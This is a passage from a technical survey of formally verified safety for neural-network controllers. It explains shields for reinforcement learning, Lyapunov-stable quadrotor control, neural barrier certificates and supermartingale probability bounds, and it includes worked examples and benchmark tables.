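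Correcting unsafe actions preserves convergence only if the shield chooses replacements the same way throughout training. Otherwise, the same choice by the agent could start having different effects partway through.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. This lets the agent learn about several actions in one step. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that the only agent to learn the best route was one that ranked three actions and was not punished for corrected ones. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or that were punished, settled on worse routes.

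In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of the experiment, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four domains tested. However, the grid-world models were exact, so those results do not show how much a shield reduces performance when its model is coarse.

### A verified program beside the network

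The angle and speed of a pendulum vary continuously, so a program cannot list all its states. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the safe region with a formula. Zhu and colleagues found that neural-network verifiers could not prove that a network would keep a complex physical system safe indefinitely, so they left the network unverified and synthesised a much simpler program that they could prove safe.

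To balance a pendulum, the program multiplies the angle η and the angular velocity ω each by a constant and adds the results. A random search finds the constants by shifting them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, simulating both versions, and moving towards the one with the better score. The score measures how well the program imitates the network, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. The search produced the program −12.05η − 5.87ω.

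The safety proof uses a function E of the system's state. E must be positive at every unsafe state and at most zero at every starting state, and it must never increase between steps while the program is in control. Under the program's control, the system therefore stays in the region where E is at most zero, called an invariant, and never reaches an unsafe state. Zhu and colleagues use a polynomial for E and find its coefficients by convex optimisation.

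For example, suppose a cart's position is x, each action moves the cart by a chosen distance, and positions 2 or more from the centre, x = 0, are unsafe. The program moves the cart halfway back to the centre at each step. If the cart starts between −1 and 1, E = x² − 1 meets all three conditions, so the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant.

While the system runs, the shield predicts the state that the network's action will lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the system carries out the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action. For example, if the cart is at 0.8 and the network proposes moving it by 0.5, the shield rejects the move to 1.3, and the program moves the cart to 0.4.

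One simple formula may not control the system safely from every starting state. When a proof fails, the method tries a smaller set of starting states and then synthesises further formulas for the rest. The search is not guaranteed to finish, but it succeeded on all 15 benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each benchmark, each 5,000 steps long. Without a shield, the networks failed on eight of the 15 benchmarks, and the shields prevented every failure. The table lists six of those eight. Its last two columns show the average number of steps each system needed to settle into a steady state.

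| System | Failures without shield | Overrides | Added running time | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
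| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields rarely intervened. Even the oscillator's shield overrode only 93,703 of five million decisions, less than 2%. The shielded network also settled faster than the program in every benchmark, so keeping the network was worthwhile. The comparison omits the unshielded network, so it does not show how much the shield slowed settling.

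Because the shield is separate from the network, a developer can replace it when conditions change. After Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented these failures and took 581 seconds to synthesise, whereas training networks of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. But the developer has to know about the change and put the new mass into the model.

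### Safe exploration during training

Zhu and colleagues build the shield after training, so it cannot protect the system while the network is learning. A shield built before training can provide that protection, but it may keep the agent from exploring useful behaviour. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which updates the shield as the agent learns.

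A REVEL policy combines a neural network f, a simple program g and an invariant φ that proves g safe. In state s, a worst-case model gives every next state that the network's action f(s) could lead to. If all of them are in φ, the policy takes f(s), and otherwise it takes g(s). Safety depends only on g, φ and the model, so no change to the network during training can make the policy unsafe.

Training starts with a safe program built by hand and repeats three steps:

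1. **Lift:** train the network to imitate the current program.
2. **Update:** improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the program and invariant as its shield.
3. **Project:** find a new program that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible while remaining provably safe, and compute its invariant.

The programs are piecewise linear: they divide the states into regions and apply a linear formula in each. In the projection step, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a formula to each part. After each adjustment, it moves the formula's coefficients back into a box of values it has proved safe. The proof passes boxes of possible states through the model and the program, much as interval bound propagation passes boxes through a network. REVEL never has to verify the network itself. Anderson and colleagues report that leading verifiers could not verify any of their benchmark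 networks within half an hour.

REVEL was tested on ten control problems against two other algorithms. One was DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained with a penalty for violations. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition on eight of the ten problems. On the pendulum, for example, DDPG averaged 92.4 violations per training run and CPO 9,906. REVEL's proof rules out violations as long as the worst-case model is right.

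REVEL roughly matched or beat DDPG on seven problems and did slightly worse on two. It did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two. On four problems, it also did better than a version of REVEL that never updated its shield, two of them by a wide margin.

In a cruise-control problem, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. DDPG and CPO braked too late and crashed. The policy with the fixed shield braked earliest, while REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

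Updating the shield greatly increases training time. On eight of the ten problems, shield updates took an average of 87% of REVEL's training time. On one road-following problem, shield updates took about seven hours and network updates took 16 minutes. On the other two problems, which had simpler safety conditions, shield updates took less than a tenth of the training time.

### When some risk is unavoidable

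On an icy road, every action may carry some risk of a crash. A classical shield treats any possible outcome as if it will happen, so it may block almost everything. Designers may prefer to allow harm with a small probability, such as 1%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield then cannot always guarantee safety without interfering with policies that are already safe. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability.)

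In their example, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, and the probability of harm must not exceed 50%. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes harm. A policy that chooses the harmful action only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that chooses it only in the right room. A shield that allows both policies must allow the harmful action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always causes harm. The shield observes only the room the agent enters and has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. A safe shield must therefore block one of the two policies, although each is safe by itself.

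One common type of probabilistic shield blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest action available at that moment. Heck and colleagues point out that this does not limit the total risk, because the agent can keep taking acceptable risks until their sum is too high.

They propose shields that do guarantee the limit and allow as much as possible within it. In the two-room example, such a shield would allow the harmful action in one room and block it in the other. These shields start out cautious and allow more as they process records of past situations and actions. In experiments, they were much more permissive than the other safe shields, though they can need very large sets of records.

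Even a shield that allows some risk can greatly reduce violations. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. The shielded agent reached a high reward early in training with few violations, while the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### What caution costs

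A shield blocks every action it cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones. Suppose the valve in the small tank always raises the level by exactly 1, and the agent earns more reward for keeping the tank fuller. The best policy would alternate between levels 3 and 4. But the shield's model allows for a rise of 2, so the shield forbids opening the valve at level 3. In the long run, the agent can do no better than alternate between levels 2 and 3.

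With a coarser model, the shield permits fewer actions. If the model allows a rise of 1 to 3, the shield can permit opening only at level 1. If it allows a rise of 1 to 4, the repeated deletions leave no level with an action that is guaranteed to be safe, so no shield exists, even though the real tank is easy to control.

A shield can also be too cautious because its invariant is smaller than the actual safe region. In the cart example, the shield rejected a move to 1.3, although the program could have brought the cart back from there. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the oscillator shield's overrides prevented an unsafe decision, so about a quarter were unnecessary.

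Higher-degree polynomials can describe larger invariants, but they take longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 reduced overrides only from 128,851 to 123,671, while the shield's added running time rose from 6.97% to 26.85%. For the pendulum, the same change reduced overrides by about a quarter and barely affected running time. For the eight-car platoon, the method found no suitable invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

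Frequent intervention can also slow learning. When the program acts in place of the network, the result does not depend on the network's choice, so the network learns nothing useful from it. Anderson and colleagues prove a bound on how far REVEL's shields fall short of the best possible shield, and the bound grows with the probability that the shield intervenes.

A wrong model is more dangerous than a coarse one because the guarantee no longer holds. If the valve in the small tank sometimes raises the level by 3, the shield still allows opening it at level 2, and the tank can overflow. Once the environment departs from the model, Alshiekh and colleagues' shields may allow any action, because every such departure counts as a win for the system in the game.

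The models for continuous systems also contain approximations. Zhu and colleagues simulate in steps of 0.01 seconds and assume that the rate of change is constant during each step. They acknowledge that this can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. Anderson and colleagues built a worst-case model by hand for each problem, with upper and lower bounds on functions that their verifier could not handle exactly. A worst-case model is safer if the bounds are right, but REVEL cannot correct them during training. Their experiments also required safety only for a limited time.

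*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) applies shields to agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded experience. The shields improved the average result over the worst 1% of cases. With little data, however, the shielded policies were cautious, staying safe but earning little reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) aims to make a shield less cautious when the system's dynamics are unknown. The shield learns a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The shield lets the system leave the verified invariant if a backup controller can probably bring it back within a set number of steps without passing through an unsafe state. Such a shield could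 let the cart move to 1.3, because the program would return it to 0.65 at the next step.

The guarantee is probabilistic, and the risks allowed at each step add up. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the shield can allow a risk of only 0.001% per step. The method also assumes the designer already has a backup controller and a region that this controller never leaves, so the designer still needs some reliable knowledge of the system.

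Goodall and Belardinelli report that, on a set of continuous control tasks, their method had no safety violations and earned more reward than various other safe-learning methods.

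## A quadrotor controller trained with its stability proof

A shield can keep a drone away from obstacles, but it does not prove that the drone will get where it should go. A designer may want to prove that a drone always returns to a steady hover after a gust tilts it. Researchers have done this for simulated drones by training a neural network that controls the drone together with a second function used to prove that the network returns the drone to a hover.

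The drone is usually a planar quadrotor, a simplified model that moves in a vertical plane and is controlled by two thrusts. Its state consists of six numbers: horizontal position, height, tilt, and the rate at which each changes. All six are zero at the target state, a level hover at the chosen point.

### A quantity that falls at every step

The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that serves as a measure of its distance from the target. V must satisfy three conditions:

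- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive at every other state.
- If the controller moves the system from x to x′ in one step, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at each step. After 50 steps it is at most about 0.5% of its starting value, so the system converges to the target. The function E in Zhu and colleagues' shields only had to not increase, which keeps a system inside a region but does not necessarily bring it to any particular point.

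For example, suppose a command u moves a cart on a line from x to x + 0.1u, and the controller chooses u = −x. The next position is 0.9x. The function V(x) = x² is zero at the target, x = 0, and positive elsewhere. Its next value is 0.81x², which is less than 0.9x², so the third condition holds for κ = 0.1.

This cart satisfies the conditions everywhere, but a drone with limited thrust may satisfy them only near its target. The proof then covers a bounded region, and the system must be unable to leave it. Suppose a different controller overshoots, so that x′ = −0.9x, and a verifier has checked that V falls only for positions between −1 and 2. A cart at 2 moves to −1.8. V falls from 4 to 3.24, but −1.8 is outside the checked range, so the check does not rule out V rising from there.

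Designers prevent this by restricting the region to states where V is below some threshold ρ. Since V falls at each step, it cannot climb back to ρ. But the system could still leave the box B of states that the verifier checks. Earlier methods chose ρ small enough for every state with V below ρ to lie inside the box. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) requires only that each state in the region has its next state in the box. For the overshooting cart, the earlier rule gives the positions between −1 and 1, while the newer rule extends the region to 1.11.

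The difference grows with the number of state variables. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two coordinates are both multiplied by 0.9 at each step, V is the sum of their squares, and the box is a square. The earlier rule certifies only the largest disc that fits inside the square, which is 79% of its area, and the new rule certifies the whole square. With six coordinates, the corresponding ball would fill 8% of the box.

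Earlier methods also required V to fall throughout the box, even at states outside the region. For the quadrotor, Yang and colleagues found that an attack could always find a violation of this requirement during training. Their weaker condition requires that, at every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is in the box.

### Training the controller and V together

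Some of these requirements hold by construction. V is a quadratic function of the difference d between the state and the target, V = dᵀ(εI + RᵀR)d, where training adjusts the matrix R and ε is a small positive constant. V is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any R. The controller subtracts the network's output at the target from its output at the current state, adds the thrust needed to hover, and clips the result to the motors' limits. This ensures that it commands hover thrust at the target and never requests more or less thrust than the motors can produce. It only remains to prove that V decreases and that the state stays inside the box.

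Training needs a number that measures how badly a state x violates the condition. Yang and colleagues use the smaller of two quantities: ρ − V(x), which is positive only inside the region, and the amount by which V misses its required fall, plus a penalty if the next state is outside the box. The smaller quantity is positive only if x is in the region and either V falls too little or the next state is outside the box. For example, suppose ρ = 1, κ = 0.1 and a weak controller moves the cart from x to 0.98x. At x = 0.5, V falls from 0.25 to 0.2401 when it should fall to 0.225, so the violation is 0.0151. At x = 2, the smaller quantity is −3, which counts as no violation because the state is outside the region.

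Yang and colleagues use counterexample-guided training and search for the counterexamples with a gradient attack. Each round adjusts the controller and V together to reduce the violations at all the states found so far. Another term in the loss enlarges the region by pushing V below ρ at chosen states, and a penalty on the size of the weights makes the final networks easier to verify. Some earlier methods ran an exact solver in every round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient attack was enough and takes much less computation, and they ran the verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, only after training.

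Yang and colleagues report that the final verification took 1.1 hours for the quadrotor. It took 8.9 hours for a version with less complete sensors. By comparison, training the quadrotor controller took about eight minutes when Shi and colleagues later ran the released code.

A controller can withstand every attack and still be slow to verify, as the cart shows. Suppose the controller gives x′ = 0.9x, and a verifier using plain intervals checks positions from a to b, both positive. It bounds the next V above by 0.81b² and the current V below by a². With κ = 0.1, the proof succeeds only if 0.81b² ≤ 0.9a², so b can be at most 5.4% larger than a. Covering the positions from 0.001 to 1 takes 132 such intervals. A controller with x′ = 0.5x needs only 11. Attacks find no counterexample for either controller, so training on counterexamples does not favor the second.

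No finite number of these intervals reaches the target, because the required fall in V shrinks to zero there. Linear bounds are tighter than intervals, but states near the target still need tight bounds, so Yang and colleagues changed the verifier to favour splitting the box at the target. To handle the target, the example code in Li and colleagues' tutorial lets V fall by up to 10⁻⁶ less than required. With κ = 0.1, such a proof guarantees only that V eventually drops to about 10⁻⁵. This is slightly weaker than convergence to the target, though the difference would hardly matter for most drones.

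### Training on bounds over boxes

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the verifier's bounds instead. Their method, CT-BaB, applies certified training to the violation measure above. Certified image classifiers need a bound only on a small box around each image, whereas a stability proof has to cover every state in B. A single bound on the whole of B would be far too loose to train on, so CT-BaB divides B into smaller boxes and keeps dividing them as training proceeds:

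1. Cut B into a grid of boxes. The quadrotor starts with 46,336.
2. For each box, compute an upper bound on the violation at any state inside it. The method uses CROWN's linear bounds, with interval bounds for the hidden layers.
3. Adjust the controller and V to lower the bounds that are above zero. A small extra term does the same for the worst violation that an attack finds in each box.
4. After each pass through the boxes, cut in half every box whose bound is still above zero. The method tries a cut along each state variable and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss.
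5. When training ends, run alpha-beta-CROWN on the finished networks, with further splitting where necessary.

The loss also has to reward a large region, because training could otherwise satisfy the condition by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, leaving almost no states with a guarantee. CT-BaB samples random states from B, and if too few have V below ρ, it adds a penalty that lowers V at the others.

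Splitting only the difficult boxes saves a lot of work. Halving all the quadrotor's initial boxes twice along each of the six variables would produce 190 million boxes. CT-BaB finished with 29 million, concentrated where the bounds were loose. By then, 95.6% of them had a proof, and the rest needed further splitting.

The last step can start from the boxes that training produced, so the verifier does not have to find the difficult areas again. The boxes must still cover all of B, because a gap would leave states unchecked. Yang and colleagues found that the verification code for an earlier controller for a vertical-takeoff aircraft had missed parts of the box. After they corrected the code, the earlier training method no longer worked on that aircraft. CT-BaB later produced a verified controller for it.

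### Faster proofs and larger regions

Shi and colleagues compare their controllers with those of Yang and colleagues. The size of a region is its volume in state space, so sizes are comparable only within a row. In the rows marked "partial sensors", the controller cannot observe the full state, so another network, called an observer, estimates it.

| System | Variables | Region, counterexample training | Verification time | Region, CT-BaB | Verification time |
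|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239.04 | 33 s | 505.4 | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187.20 | 25 s | 457.9 | 2.2 s |
| Pendulum, partial sensors | 4 | 6.26 | 94 s | 12.23 | 5.3 s |
| Vehicle following a path, strong steering | 2 | 18.27 | 39 s | 20.79 | 3.0 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.39 | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, partial sensors | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h |

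For the quadrotor, verification is 80 times faster and the region is 16 times larger. With partial sensors, verification is 11 times faster and the region is 164 times larger. The region sizes are volumes, which multiply the gains in all the variables, so an eight-dimensional region with 164 times the volume is on average only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

Reusing the training boxes accounts for part of the speed. Without them, verifying the quadrotor controller took 144 seconds, still about 27 times faster than verifying the counterexample-trained controller. With partial sensors and no reused boxes, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours, so the 0.8-hour proof depends on reusing them.

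Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial reports a smaller speedup for the planar quadrotor, with a certified model verifying 5 times faster than a counterexample-trained one. Both sources favour certified training, but the measurements by Shi and colleagues are more informative because the tutorial gives no running times or region sizes for this comparison.

CT-BaB moves much of the work into training. For the quadrotor, training takes 1.5 hours and verification brings the total to 1.51, compared with 1.24 hours for the counterexample method, so the main benefit is the larger region. With partial sensors, CT-BaB cuts the total from 9.0 hours to 2.8.

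All these proofs rely on one verifier, and until recently VNN-COMP's file format made it awkward to check the same conditions with others. A Lyapunov condition uses V twice, for the current state and for the next one. If V is a network, the specification has to apply the same network twice, which the old format could not express directly. Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 can, and that it also allows nonlinear operations, such as the sines and cosines in a drone's equations of motion. The competition caps the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, which is less time than the single proof for the counterexample-trained quadrotor with partial sensors took.

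### Small systems, bounded regions and exact models

The largest system in the table has eight variables. Four are the drone's height and tilt and their rates of change. The other four are the errors in the observer's estimates, which are included because the proof has to hold even when the initial estimates are wrong. The drone measures its distance from the ground along a few laser beams, but a controller that works from camera images would have far too many inputs to split boxes along every one. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal values instead, but they have not tried it.

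The networks are also small. The quadrotor's controller has two layers, with eight neurons in each hidden layer. A drone could easily run a much larger network, but the verifier would have to bound that network on millions of boxes. For the controller with partial sensors, the verifier visited 2.7 billion boxes.

Even the enlarged regions fill a small part of the boxes that contain them. The quadrotor's box allows positions up to 0.75 metres from the target, any tilt, and speeds up to 4 metres per second in each direction. The certified region fills 1% of this box. With partial sensors, the box extends 10 centimetres above and below the target height, and the region fills about 0.1% of it. The proof does not cover states outside the region, though a controller may well recover from many of them.

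The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are exact. Its quadrotor has a mass of 0.486 kilograms, flies in still air and has constant acceleration during each time step of a hundredth of a second. As with the pendulum's shield, a change in mass would require a new proof. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes an earlier quadrotor with an even less exact model, a neural network trained to approximate the equations of motion. In 10,000 simulations using the original equations, the controller stabilised the drone from more starting states than a standard linear controller did.

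Li and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows for disturbances such as wind. It lets V exceed its usual limit at each step by an amount that depends on the disturbance. Suppose V is |x| and the cart's next position is 0.9x + w, where the disturbance w is between -0.05 and 0.05. The next V is then at most 0.9V + 0.05. If V starts at or below 0.5, it remains in that range, and if it starts higher, it falls towards 0.5. The guarantee changes from reaching the target to staying near it. The verifier must also check every allowed disturbance at every state, so each component of the disturbance adds a dimension to the box.

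### Certified performance for linear systems

A stable controller can still be slow or waste energy. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) use a function like V to bound a controller's total cost as well. They study neural networks that control systems with linear equations of motion, such as the cart.

The networks are implicit, meaning that their hidden values may depend on one another in a loop, so they can't be computed layer by layer as in an ordinary network. The hidden values η must instead satisfy η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), where y is the measurement and φ is an activation function such as ReLU. If the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1, this equation has exactly one solution. Training moves W back within this limit after every update, so the network always has a definite output.

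The stability proof relies on a ReLU's output always lying between zero and its input. The designer searches for a quadratic V that falls for every function with this property, without splitting the states into boxes. For a fixed controller, this search is a convex optimisation problem. It can fail on stable controllers because V must also fall for functions that the network does not use. Training is still heuristic, and the designer accepts a controller only if the search succeeds afterwards.

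V must fall at each step by at least the cost of that step, so that the costs of all future steps add up to no more than V at the start. In one example, Calafiore and El Ghaoui certified a cost of at most 1.3006x₀² from a starting position x₀, about 21% above the true cost of 1.0744x₀². Removing the loop from the network raised the true cost only to 1.0789x₀², so the loop contributed very little.

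The paper also proves that a neural controller can outperform every linear one when the command is limited. In its example, x′ = 1.5x + u, the command u must stay between −1 and 1, and the starting position is equally likely to be anywhere in the same range. The cost is the sum of the squared positions. A linear controller has to respect the limit from every starting position, so its first command can be no stronger than −x. From 0.6, it can bring the system no closer to 0 than 0.3. A network with two ReLUs can compute −1.5x and clip it to the limits, which moves the system from 0.6 straight to 0. The network's average cost is 0.361, while no linear controller, even one that remembers past positions, can achieve less than 0.417.

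The proof is a direct calculation and does not use the matrix certificate. The winning network is a linear controller with its output clipped, which is a common design in engineering. It has no loop, so the result is not evidence that implicit networks are better than ordinary ones. The network has an advantage because the theorem compares it only with linear controllers whose output is not clipped.

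The example also shows why some stability guarantees have to be limited to a region. From x = 2, the strongest allowed command leaves the system at 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2, and from any position beyond 2, the system moves farther away even under that command. No controller can bring it back, so no certificate can cover every starting position.

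## Safety certificates proved during training

A verifier proved the quadrotor's stability after training. Other researchers train until the loss is low enough to complete the proof, so they don't need a separate verification run. They have done this mostly to prove safety, meaning that a system never enters a set of unsafe states.

### A boundary the system cannot cross

The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that gives each state a number and separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions for systems that move continuously in time:

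- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes B fall.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to take B from zero or below to above zero. B changes continuously along the path, so it would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. B may rise or fall anywhere else. Zhu and colleagues' shields use a stricter condition, that the function E must not increase at any step, because a system that moves in separate steps can jump over a boundary.

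For example, suppose a cart at position x always moves towards 0 at speed |x|. It starts between 0 and 1, and positions between 2 and 3 are unsafe. The function B(x) = x − 1.5 is at most −0.5 at the start and at least 0.5 in the unsafe region. At x = 1.5, where B is zero, the cart moves left and B falls, so B never becomes positive and the cart never reaches the unsafe region.

In this work, the neural network is the certificate B. Training does not change the system, whose equations of motion the designer supplies.

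### A loss that completes the proof

Earlier tools use counterexample-guided training, in which B can satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and still violate them elsewhere. Suppose B(x) = x − c, training adjusts only c, and the sampled starting positions are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. At c = 0.8, B satisfies the second condition at all three samples but violates it for a cart that starts at 0.9, where B is 0.1.

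Set-based training computes bounds on B over the whole starting set. In the example, the upper bound is 1 − c, so the loss stays above zero until c reaches 1. The full loss adds up the violations of all three conditions, using the lowest value B could take on the unsafe set, the highest value it could take on the starting set, and the fastest rate at which it could rise on the boundary. Because the bounds are sound, a loss of zero proves all three conditions, so training can stop. CT-BaB also trains on bounds, but a verifier produces the final proof.

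The third condition is the hardest to bound because the boundary moves whenever training changes B. At each training step, the method splits the state space and discards the pieces where B provably cannot be zero, so the remaining pieces contain the boundary. On each remaining piece, the method bounds the gradient of B and the system's velocity, then combines these bounds to bound B's rate of change.

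The pieces are zonotopes, which lose less information than boxes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. If two neurons depend on the same input, they share a variable, so their contributions can cancel. For x between 0 and 1, this gives the exact value of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is 0, while intervals give only the range from −1 to 1.

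The user still has to trust the code that computes the bounds, which is now part of the training program. A bug in that code could produce a false proof, though the user can check the finished certificate with an independent verifier.

### Comparison with tools that train and verify in turn

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables, starting from ten random networks for each. They compared their method with SynNBC and FOSSIL, two tools that alternate between training and verification. The table gives average times for some of the systems, with the number of training epochs or training-verification cycles in brackets.

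| Equations of motion | Variables | Set-based (epochs) | SynNBC (cycles) | FOSSIL (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s (25) | 11.6 s (5.0) | 9.9 s (4.9) |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s (643) | 25.6 s (3.3) | 47.7 s (17.4) |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 s (235) | 0.7 s (1.0) | 1.0 s (2.1) |
| Polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s (40) | 1.2 s (1.0) | 0.5 s (1.3) |
| With an exponential and a sine | 2 | 19.0 s (1,799) | Unsupported | 0.1 s (1.1) |
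| With sines | 9 | 1.1 s (399) | Unsupported | 1.6 s (1.0) |

The bracketed figures are not directly comparable because one FOSSIL cycle can contain up to 1,000 epochs. Set-based training found a certificate in every run, while FOSSIL succeeded in 80% of runs on the eight-variable linear system and 70% on a six-variable one. SynNBC found certificates for five of the 13 systems because it supports only polynomial equations and simple arrangements of starting and unsafe sets.

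FOSSIL is faster on four of the 13 systems in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' results, although they describe it as consistently slower. On the system with an exponential, it is 190 times as fast.

The perfect success rate also depended on choosing the network, learning rate and state-space splitting separately for each system. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network and the splitting on three systems, many runs failed. On the system with an exponential, a network with a single linear layer failed in all 40 runs, while a deeper network succeeded in 90% of runs with the best splitting and in none with the coarsest. On the four-variable linear system, the single-layer network always succeeded, but the deeper one succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs.

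With a single linear layer, B is a linear function and its boundary is flat. All the certificates for systems with four or more variables were linear, so the experiments do not show how the method performs with curved boundaries in high dimensions. The time per training step grows in proportion to the number of pieces that enclose the boundary, which can grow exponentially with the number of variables the method splits. For systems with six or more variables, Kranzlmüller and colleagues split along only two variables.

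### A failed search proves nothing about the system

A system may be safe even if the loss never reaches zero. Suppose the cart can start anywhere between −1 and 1, and positions 2 or more from the centre are unsafe. The cart is safe because it always moves towards 0, and B(x) = x² − 2 proves this. No linear B can prove it, because a linear B that is positive at −2 and 2 is also positive at 0, which is a starting position. Training a linear certificate for this cart would therefore fail however long it ran.

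Training can also fail because the bounds are too loose or the optimiser gets stuck. Showing that a system is unsafe requires a path from a starting state to an unsafe one.

### Bounding the probability of harm

If random disturbances make some risk unavoidable, a designer can instead try to prove that the system avoids the unsafe states with probability at least p.

The proof uses a supermartingale, a randomly changing quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The supermartingales used here are also never negative. An example is the money held by a gambler who cannot borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games.

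Suppose the gambler starts with at most 1 euro and stops on reaching L euros. On average, the gambler never has more than the starting amount. If the probability of reaching L is q, the cases where the gambler reaches L contribute qL to the average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So qL is at most 1, and q is at most 1/L.

To prove that a system avoids unsafe states with probability at least p, the designer needs a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. The expected value of V must also not rise from one step to the next while V is below 1/(1 − p). Under these conditions, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p, so the system reaches an unsafe state with at most that probability. For p = 0.99, V starts at 1 or less and must be at least 100 at every unsafe state, so at most 1% of runs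 reach one.

This limit covers all future time, whereas the risks in Goodall and Belardinelli's shield add up from step to step.

A better V can prove a higher probability of safety for the same system. Suppose each step either halves a cart's distance from the centre or multiplies it by 1.2, with equal probability. The cart starts within a distance of 1, and distances of 10 or more are unsafe. If V is the distance, its expected value falls by 15% at each step, and V is at least 10 at every unsafe position, so the risk is at most 10%. The square of the distance also falls on average and is at least 100 at those positions, which lowers the bound on the risk to 1%. The cube lowers it to 0.1%. The fourth power does not work because its expected value rises.

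### Training a policy and its certificate in a loop

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that trains a neural policy together with a neural V. Its guarantee covers reaching a target as well as avoiding unsafe states. At every step, V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount until the system reaches the target or V reaches the threshold. Since V cannot fall below zero, this decrease cannot continue forever, so with probability at least p the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), used a similar function to prove stability but did not consider unsafe states.

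The method first trains the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then uses counterexample-guided training to adjust the policy and V together on a grid of states, refining the grid after each failed check. If time runs out, the method returns "Unknown".

V is non-negative because its last layer can output only positive numbers. The verifier uses interval bounds to check the starting and unsafe states. It checks the expected decrease in V only at grid points, but requires a larger decrease than the theorem does, to allow for the states in between. The extra amount is the grid spacing times a constant K, which depends on the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the system's next state (limits on how fast each can change). K is 3 if all three Lipschitz constants are 1, and 14 if they are all 2. Training therefore penalises large Lipschitz constants, so that a coarser grid is enough.

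Within a three-hour limit, Žikelić and colleagues proved probabilities of up to 93.3% for a simple two-variable system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. With an adaptation of their earlier method, which considers the unsafe states only after training, they proved 83.4% for the two-variable system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and failed on the obstacle task.

Another experiment started with policies that had received little training. The method found no certificate for any of them when it kept the policies fixed and trained only V. When it trained the policies and V together, it proved 96.7% for the two-variable system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. A follow-up, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), uses the same kind of loop.

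### Noise that acts continuously

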